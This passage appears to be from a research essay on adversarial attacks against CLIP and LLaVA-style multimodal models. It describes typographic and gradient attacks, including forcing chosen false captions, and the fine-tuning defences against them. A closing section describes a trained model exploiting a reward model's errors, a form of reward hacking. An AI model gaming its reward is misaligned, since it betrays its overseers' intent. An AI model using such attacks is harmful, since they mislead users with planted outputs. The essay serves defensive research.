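4. Choose the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's.

The wording of the text affects accuracy, because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Putting the class name into "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added 3.5 more. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

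Radford and colleagues note that this procedure amounts to a linear classifier on top of the image encoder, with weights that come from the text encoder. An attacker can therefore treat it like any other classifier, using gradients through the image encoder to alter the picture until its embedding is closer to the text embedding of another class.

### The gains on unfamiliar pictures

CLIP did extremely well on natural distribution shifts. OpenAI compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test:

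| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet Rendition (paintings, cartoons and so on) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet Adversarial, or ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The photographs in ImageNet-A (last row) are unmodified, so that result is not about adversarial examples. A ResNet-50 got all of these photographs wrong, so a ResNet-101, which has almost the same design, was bound to do badly.

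CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under seven natural distribution shifts. Their effective robustness was far higher than that of any earlier method. Radford and colleagues then tested whether training on ImageNet causes much of the gap. They fitted a new linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose creators had copied ImageNet's procedure, but fell by 4.7 points on renditions and 3.8 points on ObjectNet.

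Radford and colleagues based the test on the idea that a zero-shot model can't exploit patterns that hold only in a dataset it has never seen. They added in a footnote that it can still exploit misleading patterns that its own training data share with the test data. That exception matters for adversarial examples because, if the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described occur in photographs generally, they also occur in 400 million pictures from the internet and help to predict captions as well as labels.

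Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, found that CLIP handled natural shifts well mainly because its training pictures were more diverse, not because they had captions. They examined five possible causes: the number of training pictures, the kinds of pictures, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the contrastive objective. To help separate these, they built a version of ImageNet with the text that originally accompanied the pictures on Flickr, so that they could add language without changing the pictures. The four factors other than the kinds of pictures contributed little or nothing.

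CLIP is therefore another example of training on more varied data, which had already failed to protect Noisy Student and DINOv2 from PGD. Captions might still have helped against attacks, even though they don't help with natural shifts, but researchers soon tested CLIP directly.

### Written labels that override the object

The first weakness to attract wide attention could be exploited without knowing the network's weights. When someone attached a handwritten note reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. When they wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

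The attack works because CLIP has learned to read text in images. Text in online pictures often reappears in their captions, so reading it probably helped with training. Symbols can have a similar effect. CLIP classified a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank. The Decoder reports that all of this research used the second-smallest ResNet-based CLIP model, so the results don't show how the largest models would have performed.

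A written label is easy to see and exceeds any normal pixel budget, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The seriousness of the mistake is also debatable, because the picture does contain the word "iPod" and CLIP had to choose between captions that each mentioned only one object. But people asked what the object is would still answer "an apple". OpenAI wrote in a post on its *multimodal neurons* research that it believed earlier systems had not had this weakness. Learning from text therefore added a way to attack image classifiers, and it was not yet clear whether it had removed the old one.

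### Small pixel changes

Stanislav Fort attacked CLIP on CIFAR-10 about a week after its release, in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (2021). The CLIP model he used labelled 87.37% of the unaltered test pictures correctly without training on CIFAR-10. He chose a wrong class for a picture, computed how each pixel affected the probability of that class, and changed the pixels step by step to raise that probability. CLIP usually gave the wrong class a probability above 90% after fewer than 100 steps, and the changes were hard to see.

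Fort then replaced the class names without altering the pictures again. He had changed one picture of an airplane until CLIP classified it as a "frog", and when "toad" replaced "frog" in the list of options, CLIP chose "toad". Another airplane picture, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although such long descriptions worked less often. The attack had moved the picture's embedding into the region for the whole concept, so it didn't depend on a particular caption. The same altered picture could therefore also fool systems that use the same image encoder with different text.

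Two months later, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* combined pixel changes with written labels. He pasted a handwritten label with the correct class name onto each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Small pixel changes still made CLIP assign these pictures to other classes about as easily as without the labels.

When Fort restricted the attack to the pixels of the written label, it often failed, whereas changing only the rest of the picture was nearly as effective as changing all of it. He suggested that this may simply be because the label covers a small area. When he cut out an altered label and pasted it onto other pictures, it no longer determined the class.

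Fort's posts show individual examples and don't state an attack budget or a success rate. The first study that set out to repair the problem was Mao and colleagues' *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), which appeared that December. For the vulnerability of the original model, the clearest figures come from a later study of repairs by Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*. They attacked CLIP's large vision transformer, the 2021 version, with the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack, using 100 steps each:

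| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet Rendition | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 59.6% | 0.1% |

Accuracy was also 0.0% on the other nine datasets tested. The attack budget was half what RobustBench uses for ImageNet and a quarter of what it uses for CIFAR-10. CLIP misclassified every attacked ImageNet Rendition picture in the test, even though its accuracy on that dataset is among its most impressive results on natural shifts.

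### Fine-tuning with attacked pictures

Training CLIP from scratch is expensive, and adversarial training would multiply the cost. Mao and colleagues therefore started with the finished model and adapted it to attacks with a comparatively small set of pictures, a process called fine-tuning. Their method, TeCoA, works like this:

1. Compute the text embeddings of the class names in the training set, such as ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and keep them fixed.
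2. Use PGD to alter each training picture so that its embedding matches the correct class name less well than the wrong ones.
3. Adjust the image encoder so that the altered picture matches its correct class name again.

For a picture x with label y, image encoder φ, text encoder ψ and class captions t₁ to t_K, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}$$

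Mao and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with text embeddings as the last layer, aiming for robustness that extends to classes outside the training set. They found that it does to a considerable extent. Averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, robust accuracy rose by more than 31 percentage points. They also tried keeping the weights fixed and training only some additional inputs to the image encoder. This worked better than fine-tuning the weights when they trained without text, but worse when they trained with it.

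Schlarmann and colleagues identified two drawbacks of TeCoA. The only text it uses is the names of ImageNet classes, so it can distort the embeddings that CLIP uses to distinguish, say, two models of car. It also compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it could cause errors in a larger system that takes the embedding as input.

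Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy of the original image encoder, φ_Org, and trains the new one to give attacked pictures the embeddings that the original gave to the unaltered ones:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

An attacker may also leave the picture unchanged, so a small loss means that the embeddings of unaltered pictures stay almost the same too. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this preserves zero-shot classification for any text t:

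$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|}\right)\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|$$

For example, if the original embedding has a length of 10 and the new one is 0.5 away from it, no cosine similarity can change by more than 0.1. A class whose similarity was more than 0.2 above every other class's would therefore still have the highest similarity. The same bound holds if we replace φ(x) with the embedding of an attacked picture, which explains why the robustness isn't limited to ImageNet's classes.

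They fine-tuned the large CLIP model with both methods, using ten-step PGD and two passes over ImageNet. This took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. The table shows the results on ImageNet and the average over 13 other datasets. The number after each method is the perturbation budget used in training.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
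|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

A small amount of adversarial training gave CLIP robustness that training on 400 million captions had not. TeCoA does best on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels, which also explains why its clean accuracy there went up. Its ImageNet result is therefore no longer zero-shot. FARE loses less clean accuracy on the other datasets. On photographs of cars, for instance, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and to 37.9% with TeCoA, both trained with perturbations of up to 4/255.

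FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 on the other datasets is less meaningful. One of the 13 is a collection of tissue images that either do or don't show a tumour. The original CLIP scored 52.0% on it, barely above chance, and the FARE model scored 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% under attack. An attack is unlikely to change the output of a model that gives nearly every image the same answer. Without this dataset, FARE and TeCoA both average about 31% at 4/255, although FARE keeps its lead at 2/255.

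Schlarmann and colleagues used a stricter test than Mao and colleagues, who had used a weaker version of one of the attacks. The stricter test still left out half of AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably a little lower than the reported figures.

Later papers have refined this fine-tuning. *TIMA* (2024) addresses attacks with a larger budget at test time than the 1/255 used in training, and tries to balance robustness with accuracy on new classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that fine-tuning with class-name templates and fine-tuning without text both have limitations, and proposes using higher-quality text as guidance.

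### Adversarial training from the start

All these repairs start with a vulnerable model and use far less data than CLIP's original training did. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Zeyu Wang, Cihang Xie and colleagues argued that such short fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet and damages what CLIP had learned. They instead put attacks into CLIP's original training, even though they estimated that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation. Xie had studied very deep robust networks with Yuille, and another member of the team, Brian Bartoldson, had led the work on scaling laws.

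ΔCLIP uses CLIP's contrastive loss in Mądry and colleagues' formula for adversarial training. The attacker alters the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them to the right ones. The training data came from DataComp-1B, a collection of roughly a billion image-text pairs from the web. Half of the captions were original, and another model wrote the rest. The text encoder had already been trained on unaltered data and stayed fixed.

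To save computation, Zeyu Wang and colleagues began with small pictures and weak attacks:

| Stage | Picture size | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 |

Images in the first stage have one ninth as many pixels as those in the last. The model also has to write captions, a second training task that was added after early experiments suggested it improved both clean and robust accuracy.

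The next table compares ΔCLIP with the original CLIP and the two models fine-tuned at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack at 4/255.

| Test set | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.9% / 0% | 64.1% / 30.6% | 62.2% / 23.3% | 66.7% / 49.4% |
| ImageNet Rendition | 89.1% / 0% | 74.4% / 41.9% | 80.2% / 40.7% | 91.3% / 81.5% |
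| ImageNet Sketch | 61.0% / 0% | 54.2% / 34.3% | 56.7% / 30.9% | 68.3% / 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% / 0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% / 0% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |

The ImageNet figures for TeCoA and FARE differ from Schlarmann and colleagues' by up to about two points, but ΔCLIP's lead is far larger. Zeyu Wang and colleagues report that ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on photographs of cars is about 70 points higher than the fine-tuned models'.

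ΔCLIP was trained without ImageNet labels, yet its robust accuracy on ImageNet is only 2.3 points below that of ARES's adversarially trained Swin-L transformer, which used them. ΔCLIP also has a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy, at 14.8 points compared with 17.4 for Swin-L. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used attacks of different strength, but it is some of the best evidence that scale narrows the gap when combined with adversarial training. An attacker can still change ΔCLIP's answer on about a fifth of the ImageNet pictures it labels correctly.

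It is unclear how much of ΔCLIP's improvement over TeCoA and FARE comes from attacking the model throughout training, because ΔCLIP also has a larger image encoder, more training data, better captions and an additional task, and it processes larger images. An experiment with the same encoder and data, but with attacks only in a short final stage of training, would separate these causes.

How much accuracy ΔCLIP loses in exchange for robustness is uncertain for the same reason. Zeyu Wang and colleagues describe the loss as little to none, and ΔCLIP is more accurate than the original CLIP on renditions and sketches, but ordinary training of the larger encoder on the same data might have given better results still. On ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP is 31 points less accurate than the original. The choice of training pictures could explain much of that difference, because an ordinary CLIP-style model that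 others trained on a different web collection scored only 46.5% on the same test.

### Multimodal models that use CLIP's encoder

Many models that answer questions about pictures combine an existing image encoder with an existing language model. LLaVA, a widely used open model, passes a picture through CLIP's image encoder. A small connecting network then converts the encoder's output into word-like inputs for the language model Vicuna, which writes the answer. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder but a different language model and type of connection. In both cases, the developers left the encoder unchanged during training.

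An attacker who has the weights can follow the gradient from the answer back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 this way, using 500 pictures per dataset. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles those people wrote for the same picture. Good captioning models can score above 100.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
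|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

A language model with seven billion weights did not correct the encoder's errors. OpenFlamingo was just as vulnerable, and its caption score fell from 79.7 to 1.1 under an attack of size 4/255. Replacing the encoder helped both systems, even without retraining the language model or the connecting network to work with the new encoder.

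The attacks also worked across the two systems. Pictures that Schlarmann and colleagues altered to fool OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, and pictures altered to fool LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's to 8.3. The systems have different language models but share an encoder, so the encoder is the likely source of the weakness. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 108.8 on pictures altered to fool the original OpenFlamingo. This shows protection against attackers who don't know the encoder was replaced. The table gives results for attackers who do.

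An attacker can also make a model produce a specific false caption. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing.", and tried to make LLaVA produce each of them for 25 pictures. With the original encoder and a budget of 2/255, they succeeded in all 150 cases. They used 10,000 steps per picture. The attack was much less successful with 500, so a shorter test would have overstated LLaVA's robustness. With either encoder trained at 4/255, the attack never succeeded, even with a budget of 4/255.

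Those zeros mean only that LLaVA never wrote the exact sentence the attacker wanted. An attacker who accepts any wrong description has a much easier task and can still cut the FARE version's caption score by more than half.

The robust encoders also cause more mistakes on unaltered pictures. In a test of recognising whether certain objects are present, LLaVA's average F1 score, which penalises both missed and hallucinated objects, was 84.5 with the original CLIP, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, the latter two both trained at 4/255. Zeyu Wang and colleagues report that LLaVA hallucinates far fewer objects with ΔCLIP than with FARE or TeCoA.

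They then added a second round of adversarial training. LLaVA normally learns to answer questions by predicting a sample answer one word at a time. In their version, an attacker alters the picture to make the model predict the wrong word, and the model learns to predict the right one. The resulting Δ²LLaVA improved on earlier defences by about 30% at captioning attacked pictures and about 20% at answering questions about them. When they tried the same procedure with the original CLIP encoder, training collapsed, so the procedure seems to need an encoder that is already robust.

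White-box results like these exist only for models with public weights, and LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both date from 2023, so the results don't measure how robust the leading commercial systems of 2026 are. A system that reuses a public encoder is probably exposed even if its developer keeps everything else secret, because attacks transferred easily between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. A system with its own encoder is harder to attack this way but not necessarily safe. Schlarmann and colleagues cite a successful 2023 attack on Google's Bard that used larger changes to the images.

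Zeyu Wang and colleagues found that when they attacked Δ²LLaVA, the changes to the image sometimes formed words. The attack could change only pixel values within a budget, and it was not designed to produce text. Once training had made the fragile patterns less useful to an attacker, the attack began to put text in the image, the same method as the handwritten label on the apple.

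## Whether the record supports the narrow-defect view

Calling adversarial examples a narrow defect of image classifiers can mean that current networks are trained on too little data, that they have too few weights, or that their architecture is at fault. It can also mean that the best networks are already good enough and the standard tests are artificial. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others, so it helps to work out what each one predicts.

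### Predictions and results

If too little data is to blame, a network relies on fragile patterns because they fit its training pictures by coincidence. Most of these coincidences would disappear in a larger dataset, so ordinary training on enough pictures should produce a robust network, as it does in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model. Networks trained on different pictures should also have different weaknesses, because a coincidence in one dataset is unlikely to recur in another.

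Neither prediction fits the record well. White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of DINOv2 and CLIP on ImageNet to almost zero, although both were trained on more than 100 million pictures. As early as 2013, attacks transferred to some extent between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile patterns predict the labels of new pictures, which coincidences can't do. Chance does play some part when the perturbations are very small. At that size, Crawford and colleagues found many adversarial examples that fooled only one set of weights.

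A shortage of weights is harder to rule out. Bubeck and Sellke's law gives only a minimum size, so a defender of this explanation can always reply that a much larger network would have been robust. But robustness should at least improve as networks grow, and DINOv2's robustness barely improved with size under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, larger networks and more data clearly helped, so a shortage explains part of the gap there.

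In experiments, changing the training improved robustness a great deal and changing the architecture did little, the opposite of what we would expect if the architecture were at fault. Adversarial training made the same WideResNet far more robust, while a transformer with ordinary training did no better than a ResNet-50 against perturbations of 4/255. These results cover only the designs tried so far, so a more robust one may exist.

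If the test is at fault, people should also misclassify the attacked images that fool the best classifiers, and those classifiers should do well on a fairer test.

| Supposed cause | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data or too few weights | Ordinary training at scale gives robustness | 0.3% for the largest DINOv2 and 0.0% for CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures |
| Too little data or too few weights | Adversarial training at scale closes the gap | The gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed from 28.2 points to 20.0 |
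| Architecture | A different design is robust after ordinary training | Transformers and convolutional networks both score about zero at 4/255 |
| Artificial test | People fail on the pictures that fool the best classifier | People recognised about 64% of those pictures on CIFAR-10 |

The bottom row gives the narrow-defect view its best support, because people failed on more than a third of the pictures.

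### People also misread some attacked pictures

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested 38 people on attacked photographs, each shown for about 63 milliseconds. The team could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they computed each change against ten convolutional networks at once and relied on it to transfer to people. They gave the networks an extra layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, and people had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

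A change that large could cause mistakes simply by spoiling the picture. As a control, the team flipped the same change upside down before adding it, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object. People made more mistakes with the original change than with the flipped one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the class the team had targeted more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the changes contained something that human vision responds to.

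The changes generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain has many feedback connections, which these networks lack, and given enough time those connections may correct the mistake. If so, an architecture with similar connections might be more robust, and the claim that current architectures are at fault could still be right. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that nobody can find by attacking this kind of network.

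Five years later, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a much larger effect by attacking adversarially trained networks. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The team measured changes to the pictures by their Euclidean length, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On this scale, two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise a picture after a random change of length 30.

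When the team used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to compute an image change of length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the team aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Changes of the same length computed with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people's answers.

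Gaziv and colleagues also attacked a second adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the same pictures. People typically needed a change about twice as large as this network did to make as many mistakes. The gap between people and ordinary networks is much larger, which suggests that adversarial training has removed much of the weakness that was peculiar to machines.

However, these changes were much larger than those on RobustBench. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 corresponds to a length of 6.1, about a fifth of 30. People chose the attacker's category more than 10% of the time only when the length reached about 9, so human error probably explains little of the remaining gap on ImageNet.

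Both experiments support one part of the narrow-defect view but weaken another. If people also have adversarial examples, it is unreasonable to expect a perfect score from a classifier. But the weakness is then less specific to current vision models, so there is less reason to expect better models to lose it. A model that saw exactly as people do would presumably share their adversarial examples, and an attacker with its weights could search for them much more efficiently than anyone can in a brain.

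### How much of the gap human error explains

Human error matters more on CIFAR-10, where the pictures are tiny and the attack budget is 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, 26.3 points short of perfect. Their panel judged 727 of the 10,000 attacked pictures invalid, which accounts for 7.3 points, or 28% of the shortfall.

A more generous calculation counts every mistake that people made. The three people on the panel averaged about 64% on the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the network, so their errors amount to 9.5 points, or 36% of the shortfall. But people also misclassified some of the unaltered pictures. According to the study, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they got about 89% of the originals right, and the attack caused only about 6.6 points of the shortfall.

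Part of the shortfall has nothing to do with attacks, since the network mislabels 6.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures before anyone alters them. The study doesn't report how many of these mistakes are also among the invalid pictures:

- If there is no overlap, ordinary mistakes and invalid pictures together account for 13.6 points, which leaves 12.7.
- If all of the ordinary mistakes are on invalid pictures, 19.0 points remain.

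Roughly half to three quarters of the shortfall therefore comes from pictures that the panel considered valid and the network labelled correctly until the attack.

Excluding invalid pictures doesn't bring the network any closer to human performance either, because people's scores rise too:

| Pictures | Network | Average person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.8 points |
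| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% | 17.0 points |

The human scores assume that people would correctly label every picture that the network did, which is slightly generous to people. The attack targeted the network, so people faced only a transfer attack. GPT-4 did too, and it recognised 44% of the 2,629 pictures, which would give it a score of 85.31% on the same assumption. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust than their network, because nobody had attacked GPT-4 directly. Likewise, the human score of 90.46% doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed for human vision, so the true difference between people and the network could be smaller than 17 points.

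People barely react to much larger changes computed on networks with ordinary training, so there is no reason to think that the attacked pictures that fooled CLIP stopped showing their original objects. The claim that the test is artificial therefore partly explains the failures of the best defended networks on CIFAR-10, but it explains practically nothing about the failures of networks with ordinary training.

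### Whether anyone would attack this way

A benchmark can measure a weakness correctly and still have little practical importance. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a real security problem. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and couldn't find a convincing example.

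Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to fool a copyright filter, but viewers won't mind a cropped picture or a wide border. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over without knowing any machine learning. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that developers should want a classifier that resists tiny changes if it is worse at recognising unaltered stop signs.

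They also criticised pixel budgets as a measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Other changes of the same measured size can look completely different to people.

They sorted attackers by what they are allowed to do:

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make changes nobody can detect in a picture they didn't choose | No convincing example found |
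| Keep the content of a given picture | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce something that looks innocent | Wearing a disguise that a security guard won't notice |
| Deliver certain content in any form | Spam |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

With multimodal models, attackers now have a more plausible reason to keep changes small. Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA produce false financial news by altering pixel values by at most 2/255, and a user who passed on such a picture would have no reason to be suspicious. But the attacker can still choose the picture, so it only has to look innocent, not be indistinguishable from an original that someone else supplied.

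Gilmer and colleagues' argument is a reason to give robust accuracy less weight, but not to think classifiers are more secure than they seem. An attacker who can crop, rotate or repaint a picture as well as make tiny changes has more options, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Some realistic restrictions do help the defender. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) notes that defending a model may be practical if its weights are private and attackers can submit only a limited number of inputs. It also suggests using several cameras and checking whether their pictures agree. A more realistic test could therefore give a higher or lower score than AutoAttack, depending on which restrictions it changes.

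### The case for a general failure

The strongest evidence for the general-failure view is that the weakness persisted through many different improvements. More data, more weights, attention and captions made networks better at the tasks they were trained on, and some made them much better at recognising sketches and unusual photographs. None of them produced robustness to white-box attacks at the standard budgets. Networks became robust when developers included attacks in training. The general-failure view predicts this pattern if networks learn what training rewards, whether or not that matches what people wanted.

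The success of adversarial training also supports part of the narrow-defect view, because developers can improve robustness as a separate step. Fine-tuning on adversarial images made CLIP considerably more robust, using about 0.2% as much computation as its original training. It would be surprising for so little computation to help this much if adversarial examples came from a flaw that affected everything a network had learned. But the repair is incomplete and somewhat reduces accuracy on other datasets.

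*Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single score, then compared that score with their results on benchmarks presented as measures of safety. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Static adversarial robustness correlated highly with capability, while dynamic adversarial robustness had a relatively low correlation.

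A static test gives every model the same difficult inputs, while a dynamic one searches for inputs that fool the model being tested. The result matches the record for image classifiers, where larger networks did better on Zimmerli and colleagues' fixed masks and corruptions but still failed under PGD. It also helps explain why people could sincerely disagree about whether scale was solving the problem, since the answer depended on the kind of test they had in mind. The correlation is relatively low but not zero, so greater capability may still help a little against dynamic attacks.

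If adversarial training gave networks a human idea of what a frog or a lion is, more robust networks should agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues tested this with 17 robust ImageNet networks and found no significant relationship between agreement with people and the networks' size, clean accuracy or accuracy under 100-step PGD. With only 17 networks, they could have missed a moderate relationship, but nothing in the data suggested that more robust networks were more human-like.

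They also simulated how often one of their four main networks would have agreed with people if it had matched people's categories. The simulated agreement was about 86% to 88% on the pictures made to separate that network from the others. The actual agreement was close to 50% for all four networks, far below the human standard.

Reznik and colleagues don't consider this a failure of robustness in the usual sense. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs, and the pictures they generated could be any distance from those photographs. The result shows how little the training guarantees beyond that small distance. A network can learn to resist the attacks in its training without learning the categories people expected it to learn from them.

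*Attacks without a human attacker.* In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI argued that the same weakness could interfere with efforts to make advanced AI systems safe. Many of these efforts use one AI system to help train or check another. For example, developers may train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train a second model to give answers that score highly. The argument has three steps:

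1. The reward model gives some bad answers high scores, just as an image classifier gives some altered pictures the wrong label.
2. Training changes the second model in whatever direction raises its score, so it searches for such errors in much the same way as PGD searches for harmful changes to a picture.
3. The second model learns to exploit the reward model instead of learning to give good answers.

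This can happen without anyone intending an attack. FAR.AI notes that reward models for language give high scores to gibberish, and that developers have to add a penalty to keep the second model from drifting towards it. The risk is smaller when a model learns only to imitate examples, because there is no score to exploit. A human supervisor who notices the problem in time can also correct the reward model.

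Gilmer and colleagues made a similar connection in 2018, despite their criticism of small pixel changes. They described adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Critics of the benchmark can therefore accept that adversarial examples are part of a much broader problem. Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that the problem isn't unique to learned systems, since camouflage fools people and a carefully designed input can fool a hand-written program.

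Besides the superhuman Go program, FAR.AI supports its wider claim with language models that remained exploitable after adversarial training.

The essay's forecasts are consistent with this argument but add little evidence for it. They imply an 80% chance that the problem won't be solved before transformative AI arrives. But FAR.AI counts robustness as solved if attackers can't practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so the forecasts are weak evidence about RobustBench scores. A classifier could misclassify a quarter of attacked images without making a catastrophe possible.

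FAR.AI's essay gives the pre-training of image classifiers as an example of greater capability improving robustness. The record supports this when developers also use adversarial training, either after pre-training or throughout. The essay also raises the possibility that truly intelligent systems will not be vulnerable to adversarial attack, which no result from current classifiers can exclude. But if only systems unlike any current ones would be robust, the narrow-defect view no longer predicts anything about larger versions of today's networks.

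### What persistence under scale says about goals

The fact that adversarial examples persist in larger networks is good evidence against the claim that they come from a lack of scale. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will have goals their makers didn't intend. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that exactly one of three explanations is true and that each is equally likely at first:

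| Explanation | Chance that the weakness would persist | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks are too small or have too little data | 10% | 33% | 5% |
| Training doesn't penalise the use of fragile patterns | 90% | 33% | 47% |
| AI systems tend to acquire unintended goals | 90% | 33% | 47% |

The results almost rule out the explanation based on scale, but they don't help to choose between unintended goals and a missing penalty, because both predict equally well that the vulnerability would persist. Someone who thought unintended goals the far less likely explanation before seeing the results should still think so afterwards.

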